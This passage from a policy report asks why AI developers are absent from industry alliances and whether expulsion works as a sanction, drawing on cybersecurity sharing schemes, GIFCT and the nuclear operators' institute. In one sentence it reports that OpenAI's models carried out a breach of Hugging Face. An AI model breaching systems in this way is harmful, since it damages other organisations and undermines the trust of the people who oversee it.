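Goodtech made the opposite claim, that OpenAI and Anthropic had refused to join, and gave Amodei's worries about open-weight models as Anthropic's reason. Amodei had expressed those worries in his post about the letter, but the post did not mention the alliance. The web page title of Revell's (2026) *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* similarly conflated the letter with the alliance, using the phrase "open AI alliance letter". SiliconANGLE kept to the evidence, writing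 that the three companies "have not joined".

### How to interpret an absence

An organisation may be missing from a list because nobody invited it, the body refused it, it declined, it joined only in part, or its membership lapsed, and each of these leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not invited | Entry is by invitation, and the company or the body confirms that no invitation was made | None confirmed; possibly some absences from the AI Alliance in 2023 |
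| Refused | The company or the body confirms that the company applied and was turned down | None confirmed |
| Declined | The company could have joined and explains why it did not | Meta and the EU code |
| Partly joined | The company accepts some of the commitments, or a subsidiary joins without its parent | xAI and the EU code |
| Quietly lapsed | The name is on an older list but not the current one, and nobody announced a departure | Possibly some of the names missing from the NIST consortium's list |

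When a company is missing from a consortium's member list, outsiders can first check an older copy to see whether it used to be a member. They can then check the entry rules. If anyone can enrol, the company is unlikely to have been refused, and a missing invitation matters much less. They can also look for a statement from the company about that particular consortium, and check whether the list includes any of its subsidiaries. If none of this explains the absence, outsiders should not infer a reason.

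Baidu's departure shows that even a company's own statement may leave some doubt about whether it chose to leave. Baidu said it was discussing renewal, which sounds like a lapse, but Lyons described the departure as a decision the company had made for financial reasons. Access Now's case was simpler because it announced its exit and explained it.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had never been members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. There is no evidence that they applied, and an alliance with open enrolment would have had little reason to reject them. Nvidia must have recruited the launch partners before the launch, and may not have asked these three. By September, though, they could have enrolled through a website, so staying out was a choice, even if they simply hadn't bothered to join. None of them had publicly given a reason. Google may have a partial connection through Wiz, a member security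 company that it agreed to buy in 2025, though Wiz's membership doesn't commit Google to anything.

There is much better evidence that Anthropic declined to sign the open-weights letter than that it declined to join the alliance. Anthropic knew about the letter and could have signed it, but instead published its objections, so Axios was right to report that it had declined. Goodtech drew the same conclusion about the alliance, but nobody has produced the evidence needed to support it.

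### Views about safety or business models?

Axios argued that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Developers that sell access to closed models lose business if good open models are cheap, while companies that sell chips and other hardware benefit from every additional model. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, which made their profits especially important. If absence mainly reflects safety views instead, the companies most worried about misuse should be the ones that stay away.

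Comparing the letter with the alliance is a way to test both explanations, because several companies joined one and not the other.

| Company | Signed letter by 24 July | Signed letter by 3 August | In alliance at launch | On expanded alliance roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | No | Yes | Yes, as SpaceXAI | Yes, as SpaceXAI |
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | Yes |
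| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AMD | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | No |
| Adobe | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The business explanation fits the companies that led the two efforts. Nvidia sells the chips, and Dell, Cisco and the many security companies in the alliance sell products to organisations that run their own models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power for both open and closed models. The explanation also fits the absence of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the alliance, and the similar pattern at the AI Alliance three years earlier.

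It explains the letter less well, because OpenAI signed and Anthropic refused even though they have much the same business. Their differing views are a better explanation, since Amodei gave specific objections and maintained them under heavy criticism. But OpenAI may have shared some of his safety concerns and decided that a vague letter was not worth a public fight. Axios observed that Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even when the two held similar positions.

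OpenAI and Google probably didn't stay out of the alliance because of safety objections to open models, since both had just signed a letter supporting such models. All three absent developers had also helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, so they had no general objection to joint work on open-source security. They may have thought another group was unnecessary. The alliance was also awkward for OpenAI because Nvidia's main argument for it was the recent breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own models had carried out. By September, the three companies were also planning their own standards body.

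Neither explanation accounts for the absence of Meta and AMD from the new alliance's roster. Both supported open weights in the letter, and Meta had helped to lead the AI Alliance. AMD might not have wanted to strengthen a group started by Nvidia, its rival in AI chips, but Intel also competes with Nvidia and it joined. Adobe and Salesforce joined the alliance without signing the letter. A missing name may not reflect a company's policy, since there is no other sign that Meta opposes open security tools or that Adobe opposes open models.

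Absence from the alliance is an especially poor guide to how careful a company is. The three absent developers came top in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ratings, while xAI and Mistral, both founding partners of the alliance, came seventh and last. The institute's expert ratings don't prove that the absent developers are safer, but they are a reason not to treat the alliance's roster as a list of the more careful AI developers.

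## Does refusing or expelling a member work as a sanction?

No AI safety consortium appears to have publicly expelled or suspended a member for unsafe conduct. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had announced no departures as of summer 2026. Access Now chose to leave the Partnership on AI, and Baidu cited cost when it left. Nobody has explained most of the absences from the NIST consortium's list. The best evidence about exclusion therefore comes from other fields, especially cybersecurity, where the threat of exclusion has persuaded companies to contribute data but has been much less effective at stopping leaks.

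A consortium could penalize a member without creating a public record by asking it to resign, letting its membership lapse or dropping it from a confidential mailing list. It could also warn off a company before it applied. Even a complete record would be hard to interpret. If a body never expels anyone, its members may be obeying the rules because they fear expulsion, or breaking them because nobody checks. Responsible Care expelled no one for breaking its codes in its first decade, and its members cut pollution no faster than other chemical companies.

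### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers study the fixes to find the flaws they repair, then target computers that have not yet installed them. In 2008 Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies details of the flaws in advance so they can prepare defences. Microsoft runs MAPP alone, so it is not a consortium. But it has a membership list, a valuable benefit reserved for members, and written rules against misusing that benefit. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, and under Microsoft's current rules they may not sell tools for attacking networks.

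One member broke the agreement in 2012. That March, Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in the software that lets people control a Windows computer remotely. Within hours, code that showed how to trigger the flaw was online. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* describes how the security industry traced the leak. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own code. He had given it to ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, and ZDI denied leaking it. The code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, so the leak had to come from Microsoft or a company it had told. Microsoft concluded that a Chinese security company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, was responsible, removed it from MAPP and published its name.

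This was the first known violation since MAPP began. Microsoft also tightened its controls on the details it sent out in May, so if leaks had stopped after 2012, the expulsion would not have deserved all the credit.

Leaks may well have continued. In February 2021 Microsoft told its most trusted members about a critical flaw in Exchange, its email server software. Hackers attacked Exchange servers around the world before Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, and compromised more than 60,000 systems. According to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried that April, Microsoft's investigation focused on at least two Chinese members, but people familiar with the review thought Microsoft was unlikely to remove any Chinese company.

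Microsoft had reasons not to expel members in countries at odds with the US. Members send it information about the threats they see, and expelling these companies would reduce what it receives. Chester Wisniewski, a researcher at the security company Sophos, told Bloomberg that Microsoft "also uses the programme to its advantage". China accounted for about 2% of Microsoft's sales, and one government adviser suggested that this could affect Microsoft's disclosure policy.

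A programme can lose a major contributor by expelling a member. In an earlier case, Microsoft removed Qihoo 360, another Chinese company, from MAPP in 2020, a year after naming it one of the programme's top three contributors. Bloomberg's sources attributed the removal to US export controls on the company and mentioned no breach of MAPP's rules. FIRST, the global forum of incident-response teams, has also suspended members for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

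The next suspected leak led to a different response. Chinese hackers began breaking into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on 7 July 2025. According to FDD (2025), Microsoft had told MAPP members about the flaw they used three times between 24 June and 7 July. The hackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak, since the hackers could have found the flaw themselves. Microsoft said it had several theories about the cause.

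It changed the rules that same month anyway. Members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive demonstration code, according to Claims Journal (2025). These countries include China, where a 2021 law gives companies 48 hours to report a flaw to a ministry. Under the current rules, these members get a general description six hours before the fixes come out. Members without such a duty get guidance 24 hours ahead, and experienced ones can get it five days ahead.

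The restriction makes good sense as a precaution. The affected members now have less to leak, so Microsoft doesn't need to know who leaked, or whether anyone did. They also remain in the programme and must still report on the protections they build. But the restriction does little to reward good behaviour, because a Chinese company with a perfect record gets the same treatment as one that leaks.

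The threat of expulsion was also poorly suited to the problem. A Chinese company that kept Microsoft's secrets from its own government could be breaking the law, which would probably hurt it far more than losing MAPP membership. Dakota Cary, a consultant who studies Chinese hacking, found that China's foreign intelligence service can see the flaws that companies report. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reported that 12 of 19 companies in the programme, apparently the Chinese ones, were on public lists of "technical support units" for the Chinese authorities.

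MAPP's record is weak evidence that expelling one member deters the rest. DPTech's removal didn't prevent later suspicions of leaks, though no one can say how many more leaks there would have been without it. Microsoft has also said that some of its steps against misuse are confidential, so it may have punished members without telling the public.

### VirusTotal's rule against free-riding

Exclusion worked better at VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service. Anyone can submit a suspicious file, and antivirus programs from many companies judge whether it is malicious. In return, the companies get new malware samples to study. By 2016 some newer security companies were paying for a feed of the other companies' verdicts without contributing their own.

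On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal changed its terms to require companies that made scanners to put them on its public site if they wanted to keep receiving other companies' verdicts (*Maintaining a healthy community*, 2016). New scanners would also need a certification or an independent review that followed the antivirus testing industry's standards. Companies that refused could still get the samples, so the penalty was only partial.

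Reuters reported in *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016), carried by Firstpost, that the rule would affect three prominent Californian companies, Cylance, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. A fourth company, SentinelOne, said VirusTotal had cut it off against its will. Three of the four played down the loss, but within 14 months all of them were contributing.

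| Company | First response | Scanner added to VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Negotiated with VirusTotal | 25 August 2016 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Said it had not relied on the verdicts and expected "no impact" | 7 March 2017 |
| SentinelOne | Found another data feed and predicted that VirusTotal would matter less | 15 March 2017 |
| Cylance | Gave up access before the rule and said it had not suffered | 6 July 2017 |

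CrowdStrike's announcement came less than four months after the rule. Menn (2016) reported in *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative* that the company had first worked with VirusTotal to make their systems compatible. VirusTotal (2016) welcomed another newcomer, Invincea, the next day. SentinelOne and Cylance told Menn that August that they were staying out, and Cylance's chief executive said that losing the verdicts "has not impacted us at all", but both companies had changed their minds by the following summer.

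The rule probably caused much of this change, because companies had to make the change to receive the verdicts. Other motives may have contributed. CrowdStrike said it wanted people to see how well its scanner worked, which also served as advertising. The head of SE Labs, a testing company, told SecurityWeek that newer companies had become much more interested in independent tests since the start of 2016, months before VirusTotal made reviews compulsory.

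VirusTotal made all the companies contribute, but it couldn't make them contribute everything they had, and some contributed less than their best technology. VirusTotal (2017) described the Palo Alto Networks scanner as built for VirusTotal and not sold commercially. It compared files with a list of malicious software the company already knew about. SentinelOne supplied one machine-learning component of a larger product. Cylance joined with a promise to follow the industry's testing standards (VirusTotal, 2017).

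In the meantime, the dispute could also have harmed the security companies' customers. Andreas Marx, who ran the testing company AV-TEST, told Reuters that companies without the verdicts would detect fewer threats, making it easier for hackers to get in. Older companies such as Trend Micro had lobbied for the rule, and they had a commercial interest in hindering newer rivals. Trend Micro's complaint about free-riding was still fair. But SentinelOne said it had been willing to contribute and that VirusTotal had no way to accept its kind of analysis, so a contribution rule can shut out a company whose technology is incompatible with the platform.

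### A minimum contribution from every member

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of competing security companies, tried to prevent free-riding from the start. The companies began sharing threat data informally in 2014 and set up a non-profit in 2017. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) explained that in a typical sharing group, large companies supply most of the data, small ones mostly consume it, and the large ones come to resent this. To avoid this, the alliance required every member to contribute daily, and a company that didn't could not stay.

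The alliance later said the minimum was weekly. Its chief analytic officer, Jenkins, wrote in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that an algorithm scores each submission and gives more credit for prompt reports with useful context. Members have to share a certain amount to get access to everything the others provide. Each contribution also carries the name of the company that sent it, so submitting poor material is embarrassing.

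Michael Daniel, the alliance's chief executive, said in SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar on playing* that the alliance, which then had 26 members, had never expelled a member for free-riding or rejected an applicant for failing its criteria. The rule may have been working, since members could see the scores and correct a shortfall before anyone considered expelling them. Or companies unwilling to share may never have applied. Daniel and Jenkins both worked for the alliance, and neither compared it with a similar group that had no minimum sharing requirement.

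Members had good reason to want to stay, though. According to Palo Alto Networks, a founding member, many found that 40–50% of the shared data was new to them. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, security companies assumed that the malware was spreading by email, and each thought it had missed the messages. When the alliance's 14 members compared notes, they found that none had seen one. WannaCry was spreading through a flaw in Windows networks. An expelled company would have missed this discovery and kept looking for the email. Daniel estimated that the discovery saved 24 to 72 hours.

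The minimum covers only what members share, which the alliance can measure automatically because members send it millions of items a month. Meeting the minimum doesn't make a member's own products safer. A company could submit excellent threat data every week and still sell badly written software.

### TikTok and X in the counter-terrorism forum

Reputation matters more in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which technology companies cooperate to keep terrorists and violent extremists off their platforms. For years TikTok was not a member. In November 2025 it announced that it had joined and presented membership as recognition of its long record of work against extremism, including an active part in GIFCT's working groups (TikTok, 2025).

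TikTok was therefore doing some of GIFCT's work before it became a member. Wanting to join may have encouraged this, since an applicant has a reason to show good conduct while it waits. But TikTok also had to satisfy advertisers and regulators, who would have wanted the same thing. Its late arrival does not prove that GIFCT had refused it, because a slow review or a late application would look the same from outside.

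X was a harder case because it was already a member, and a board will find it awkward to punish a company that helps to run the group. X was a founding member of GIFCT, as Twitter, and had a seat on its board. Khaleej Times, citing The Sunday Times, reported that other members believed X's position undermined the group's credibility because of content on X from the Palestinian militant group Hamas. Complaints to a newspaper are a mild penalty, and may be a sign that members had no better one. They also hurt the complainers, since every story about X's seat reminded readers that the other companies shared a board with it.

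GIFCT has since changed some of its governance. In 2025, a programme called MAP ran the entire membership process for the first time, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025*. In December, GIFCT (2025) announced that members had elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026. Elections let members show disapproval of a company by voting it off the board without expelling it from the group, but this doesn't work for a company with a permanent seat.

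### How nuclear operators police each other

The US nuclear industry has gone much further than any of these bodies, and it relies mainly on pressure short of expulsion. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams that include staff from other companies' plants to inspect how each plant operates. It then rates the plant and shares the rating with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public.

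The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title describes the companies' position after Three Mile Island, when a bad accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Chief executives therefore cared about how their competitors ran their plants, and a poor rating embarrassed an executive in front of the people whose respect mattered most. Because the ratings were confidential, plant staff could also be fairly open with inspectors without giving campaigners or journalists a list of their failings.

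Peer pressure had limits. The institute spent years criticising how Philadelphia Electric ran its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism of the company's management to the board, and senior executives left. The company had been able to ignore the institute's earlier complaints, which were private, but now it lost money every month the plant stayed closed.

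Insurance adds to the pressure. Besides the membership condition that Trout described, the institute's ratings can affect an operator's premiums, so the insurer can charge more for a badly run plant before there is an accident or a vote on expulsion.

US reactors ran more reliably in the decades after 1979, but how much the institute contributed is hard to determine. The government tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies gained experience. Every US nuclear operator belongs to the institute, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. The confidentiality that encourages plant staff to be open also makes the ratings hard for outsiders to study. Peach Bottom is good evidence that a private body can be effective when a regulator backs it, and at least some evidence that it struggles without that backing.

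### Would a sanction by the Frontier Model Forum work?

These cases suggest four conditions for an effective sanction. Members need a benefit that they can't easily get elsewhere, and the body has to be able to detect a breach. It also needs penalties milder than expulsion, so that it can punish a useful member without losing it. For the most burdensome rules, it needs an outside authority that can impose heavier penalties.

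| Body | Is the benefit hard to replace? | Can the body detect a breach? | Steps short of expulsion | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPP | Yes, since only Microsoft can give advance details of its fixes | Sometimes, from markers in leaked code | Later and less detailed warnings, or suspension | None with power over leaks abroad |
| VirusTotal | Partly, since SentinelOne found another feed | Yes, since the scanner is either on the site or not | Loss of other companies' verdicts but not of samples | None |
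| Cyber Threat Alliance | Partly | Yes, from weekly scores | Less access to shared data | None |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes, because of insurance | Yes, by inspection | Poor ratings, criticism to executives and boards | Federal regulator and insurer |
| Frontier Model Forum | Partly | Depends on the rule | None published | None tied to membership |

The FMF's most valuable benefit is its private exchange of threat warnings. Microsoft can deny a MAPP member information that nobody else has, because it writes the software. The FMF has less leverage because its warnings come from its members, any of whom could make a separate agreement with an expelled company. A large developer also finds many flaws through its own testing. Exclusion may still have some force, since companies that said they could manage without VirusTotal came back. But they did so by adding a scanner to a website,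 which is a much smaller step than delaying a frontier model.

Withholding warnings would also put the expelled company's users at risk, but the FMF might avoid this with a compromise like VirusTotal's. It could promise to warn any developer about an attack on that developer's models, and keep the detailed analysis, shared tests and early drafts for members. An expelled company could still lose something while the public kept basic protection, though the threat of expulsion would be weaker.

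How well the FMF could detect a breach depends on the rule. To discourage leaks, it could put a different hidden mark in each member's copy of a sensitive document, much as Microsoft has marked code. To discourage free-riding, it could score contributions as the Cyber Threat Alliance does, but this would be harder with six members and few, unusual warnings. One report of a serious flaw could be worth more than a hundred trivial jailbreaks, and a simple count would encourage members to send the jailbreaks. People would have to judge the reports, and if they worked for competitors, a low score could start an argument about motives.

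Careless testing is the hardest breach to detect. A company can run too few tests before a release, or ignore a bad result, without any other member knowing. The nuclear institute sends inspectors into plants to deal with this kind of problem. The FMF asks applicants for evidence of their safety reviews, but it has described no inspections of members, and developers would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. Independent inspectors bound by confidentiality would be more acceptable. Without them, the FMF would mostly learn of careless testing after the public did.

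The FMF has published no penalties milder than expulsion. It could delay a member's access to warnings, leave it out of a working group or suspend its vote. These threats would be more believable than expulsion, because the FMF has only six members and expelling one would remove a sixth of the companies that contribute. SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft incident-reporting scheme, has no means of enforcement.

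A private rating might be even easier for the FMF to use. In the nuclear industry, chief executives see how their plants compare and can authorize spending to fix them. The FMF's board is made up mostly of policy and public affairs staff, who could relay a poor rating but probably couldn't postpone a product. To copy this part of the nuclear system, the FMF would have to show the ratings to the people who decide when to release a model.

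The FMF differs most from the nuclear institute in its lack of backing from outside authorities. No regulator or insurer is known to treat a company differently for losing its FMF membership. Customers could apply some pressure, but Askell and colleagues point out that customers have trouble judging how safe a complex AI system is. An expulsion would help them judge only if the FMF gave its reasons, which it might hesitate to do for fear of a lawsuit or of revealing a dangerous flaw.

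Insurance could give an expulsion more force. Trout proposes a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, for the catastrophic AI risks that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer could refuse to cover a company that failed an inspection, or charge it more. Trout doesn't expect the industry to create such an insurer on its own, and argues that governments would have to make this insurance compulsory. He would also ban developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries, since a company is unlikely to be strict about its own product launches.

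The FMF could probably enforce rules about keeping secrets and contributing warnings today if it kept track of both. Members give up little by following these rules, which protect a benefit they all use. By the compliance formula, a rule requiring a company to hold back a profitable model would need a much larger penalty than the loss of that benefit, and the FMF has no obvious way to impose one.

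## What do cybersecurity sharing centres show about members and outsiders?

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are the closest thing in cybersecurity to the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) private exchange of warnings, and they have a much longer record. That record suggests that a centre depends more on the trust of a few large contributors than on how many members it has. Small organisations that drop out no longer receive the centre's warnings, though the centre may lose little data.

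### How an ISAC works

Private companies own much of the infrastructure that the US government wants to protect, such as power lines, banks and telephone networks. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, under which the government encouraged each industry to set up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for sharing reports of attacks. The National Council of ISACs' *Member ISACs* page now lists 26 organisations, serving industries from water supply to space.

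An ISAC mainly checks what kind of organisation an applicant is. The aviation centre admits private aviation companies that it trusts, and the Tribal-ISAC serves federally recognised tribes. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) accepts any state, local, tribal or territorial government body. The council's descriptions mention no security standard that members must meet, so outsiders can learn little from membership about how well an organisation protects itself. Fees often depend on size. The MS-ISAC has five price tiers, and members with annual budgets under $25 million pay the lowest price, $1,495 a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

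An employee at a mid-sized bank might open a fake invoice that installs malware. The bank's security staff would look for the domain that sent the email, the file's digital fingerprint, and the address of the server that the malware contacted. These are called indicators because another organisation that finds them in its records has probably been targeted by the same attacker. The bank would send them to its ISAC with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common system that shows how widely recipients may share a report.

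| Label | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The bank chooses AMBER and asks the ISAC to leave out its name. The ISAC's analysts compare the indicators with other reports and send the indicators to all members, who block the server and search their records for it. A second bank finds that one of its computers contacted the server three weeks ago, a breach it had not noticed. The second bank tells the analysts what else the attackers did, and they pass this on, so the first bank also benefits from its report.

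Once members have had time to protect themselves, the first bank changes the label to GREEN, and the ISAC sends the indicators to centres in other industries and to the government. A week later the bank agrees to CLEAR, and the ISAC publishes a warning. A small credit union that belongs to no centre can now read it for free, but it has gone unprotected for a week longer than the members. The attackers can also read the warning and will probably move to a new server, so the indicators may soon stop working.

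The labels rely on recipients' honesty. If a report leaks, a centre can do little except remove the member responsible, and it may never learn who that was, as Microsoft found with its early-warning programme.

Anonymity makes it easier to send a first report. The oil and gas industry's centre lets members share without giving their names. But names can also build trust. Denise Anderson, who heads the Health-ISAC, told a conference that in the early days of the financial centre, FS-ISAC, banks did not want to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. When members could see who was contributing, "they shared more", she said (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

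Members sometimes help with incident response as well as sharing information. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran attacked large US banks and accidentally hit a small Midwestern bank with the same name as one of their targets. Anderson said that FS-ISAC members sent staff to help the bank restart operations. It is unclear whether the small bank was a member.

### The incentive to hold back

Each company may do better by not sharing security information, even when sharing can make every company better off. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. A company's spending lowers its own risk of a breach, and the more the company shares what it learns, the more its spending also lowers its partner's risk. Each company tries to minimise its spending plus its expected losses.

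In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of shared spending by a partner protects a company as well as a dollar of its own. If two companies would each spend $100 alone, and each shares half of what it learns, each spends about $67 and gets another $33 worth of protection from its partner. Both are as secure as they would be alone, and each spends a third less.

If one company stops sharing, its partner must spend 100 again. The company that stopped still receives half of what its partner learns, so it needs to spend only 50. The partner has the same incentive to stop, and if both do, each spends 100. Gordon and colleagues showed that when companies can choose how much to share and nothing else rewards them for sharing, they share nothing.

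Sharing doesn't always make companies more secure either. Under one of the paper's formulas, when two companies each face a potential loss of 100 and share three-quarters of what they learn, each cuts its spending from 9 to 4, and the risk of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. But in another example the risk rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the partner's information doesn't fully make up for the company's cut in its own spending. The company still benefits because it saves more than the added risk is expected to cost it. Its customers may be worse off, though, if a breach exposes their data and the company doesn't count that harm among its costs.

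Gordon and colleagues proposed charging each member for its partner's actual losses from breaches, minus a fixed rebate. A company that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the damage. This would be hard to run because the centre would have to verify every loss and estimate what the losses would have been under full sharing. The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with the same problem more crudely, by requiring a minimum contribution from members. In 2003 the ISACs had neither rule, since reporting was voluntary.

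Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more optimistic because they included customers. In their model, two competitors first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Customers feel safer buying from a company if they know that its rival shares information with it. This raises demand, so both companies can charge more. When one company shares more, the other shares and invests more too.

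They also found that companies share more when their products are closer substitutes, because sharing eases what would otherwise be fierce price competition. This is good for profits but less obviously good for customers. Larger companies also gain more from sharing, because any increase in customers' confidence applies to more sales.

These results hold only if sharing makes customers more confident. If it put them off, neither company in the model would share anything. The model never leads to full sharing because companies risk losing customers if a report leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a dispute from January 2003, when the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre. NGSS said CERT had passed details of software flaws to outsiders, including its potential competitors.

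### What large sharing schemes have added

Having thousands of members does not guarantee much new information. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that shared a free list of malicious internet domains. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of all the domains when the group listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

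So the group added the most on the subject it was founded to cover, though COVID-related domains made up only 1.4–3.6% of its list. The group mostly collected information from existing industry sources. It checked volunteers' submissions with VirusTotal before listing them, which kept false alarms low but excluded many of the submitted domains. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of existing security products, so the check probably favoured threats that the industry had already found. The study also measured only how many domains were new, and not how many attacks the list prevented.

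Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), shows how much a large exchange can depend on one contributor. The service passes cyber threat indicators between computers in real time. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. According to The Record, this was largely because a key federal agency had stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns. The inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives updated figures.

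| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

In 2021 the scheme lost half its participants, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%. The next year it lost 15 more participants, and the number of indicators fell by 92%. One of those that stopped was the federal agency, which had been sharing about 9 million indicators. The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single contributor. A private cybersecurity platform that joined that March supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

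These figures are counts of indicators, so they are better evidence of where the data came from than of how much safer it made anyone. A million stale addresses may be less useful than one timely warning. The inspector general's office asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied. They said the scheme was useful, but participants who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer.

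Because so much of the data came from a few contributors, a threat to exclude one of them would not be very believable. CISA would have harmed the scheme far more by removing its main federal contributor than by removing a hundred typical participants.

### When membership stopped being free

Federal money let the MS-ISAC, a cybersecurity sharing centre, offer free membership to state and local governments for more than 20 years. The MS-ISAC introduced fees in June 2025, as that money was running out, and the last of it ended on 30 September.

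The MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, on the day it lost its funding. Eight months later it had 5,618, about 70% fewer, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026), one of its senior vice-presidents celebrated passing 5,000 members and described "steady growth". Paid membership had grown from just over 3,000 organisations in February, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), but the centre was still far smaller than when membership was free.

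Some of the missing members may never have used the MS-ISAC much. Thousands of local governments had neither cancelled nor started paying, and the MS-ISAC began removing those that used few of its services. Fifteen states had also bought membership for all their local governments. These agreements made more than 25,000 organisations eligible and had brought in 2,895, according to *Standing Strong Together* by the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the MS-ISAC.

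Members gave different reasons for leaving. Washington State had a budget deficit, and its exit cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the money. In an earlier survey reported in the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states' access to critical cyber resources*, 95% of members said their security would suffer without the MS-ISAC's services. Most members still left or didn't pay once the centre charged a fee. They may have exaggerated the value of a free service, but a town that struggles to pay for water and rubbish collection may be unable to afford a service it values. The centre gave free or discounted membership to only 254 of its 1,592 smallest members.

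The loss of members seems to have had little effect on the centre's own information. Besides receiving written reports from members, the MS-ISAC collects data automatically from about 400,000 computers and other devices, and from nearly 1,100 sensors that monitor networks for intruders. The amount of data dipped only slightly, and John Gilligan, who runs the Center for Internet Security, said its quality was as good as before. He has an interest in reassuring paying members, and nobody outside the organisation appears to have tested the claim. Still, it fits the experience of the federal scheme, where most participants contributed little of the data.

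The governments that left had more to lose. They no longer receive the MS-ISAC's alerts on ransomware and intrusions, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they may also find it harder to get affordable cyber insurance, since insurers consider ISAC membership. A similar outside penalty could make expulsion from an AI consortium more damaging, but here it falls on towns that broke no rule and can't afford membership. No one has yet published figures on whether those towns suffered more successful attacks after leaving, which would be the best measure of what they lost.

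### Eight telecom companies start their own centre

In May 2026, AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo founded the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC (C2 ISAC). Their industry already had a centre, which dates from 1984 and is part of CISA, but the eight companies wanted a private one focused on cyber threats. The companies' chief information security officers make up the board, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). These executives can usually act on a warning themselves, unlike most of the FMF's board members.

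The main reason for the new centre was trust. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that some companies had hesitated to share sensitive data through a government body and had held back reports of activity that looked minor but was "actually tethered to bigger activity". Without officials involved, he said, companies could share rougher information earlier. Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had recently broken into nine telecom companies, which made the harm from missing such connections much clearer.

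Smaller carriers' losses are harder to determine. They kept the 1984 centre, and the eight founders said they would keep taking part in it. Small broadband providers also have their own ISAC, run by a rural broadband association. If Clancy is right that the large companies were already withholding their most sensitive reports, the new centre did not deprive small carriers of those reports. They would be worse off only if the founders stopped sharing some other reports with everyone and sent them only to the new centre. Neither centre has published figures that would show whether this is happening.

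Small carriers need the help. In January 2026 the US communications regulator warned of ransomware attacks that had disrupted service at small and medium-sized companies and locked staff out of critical files, according to IT Brew's *Telecom giants band together to form new ISAC*. The C2 ISAC's chair, Rich Baich of AT&T, said the centre would probably publish some industry practices. These could help a small carrier improve its general defences, but would be much less useful during an attack than a live warning.

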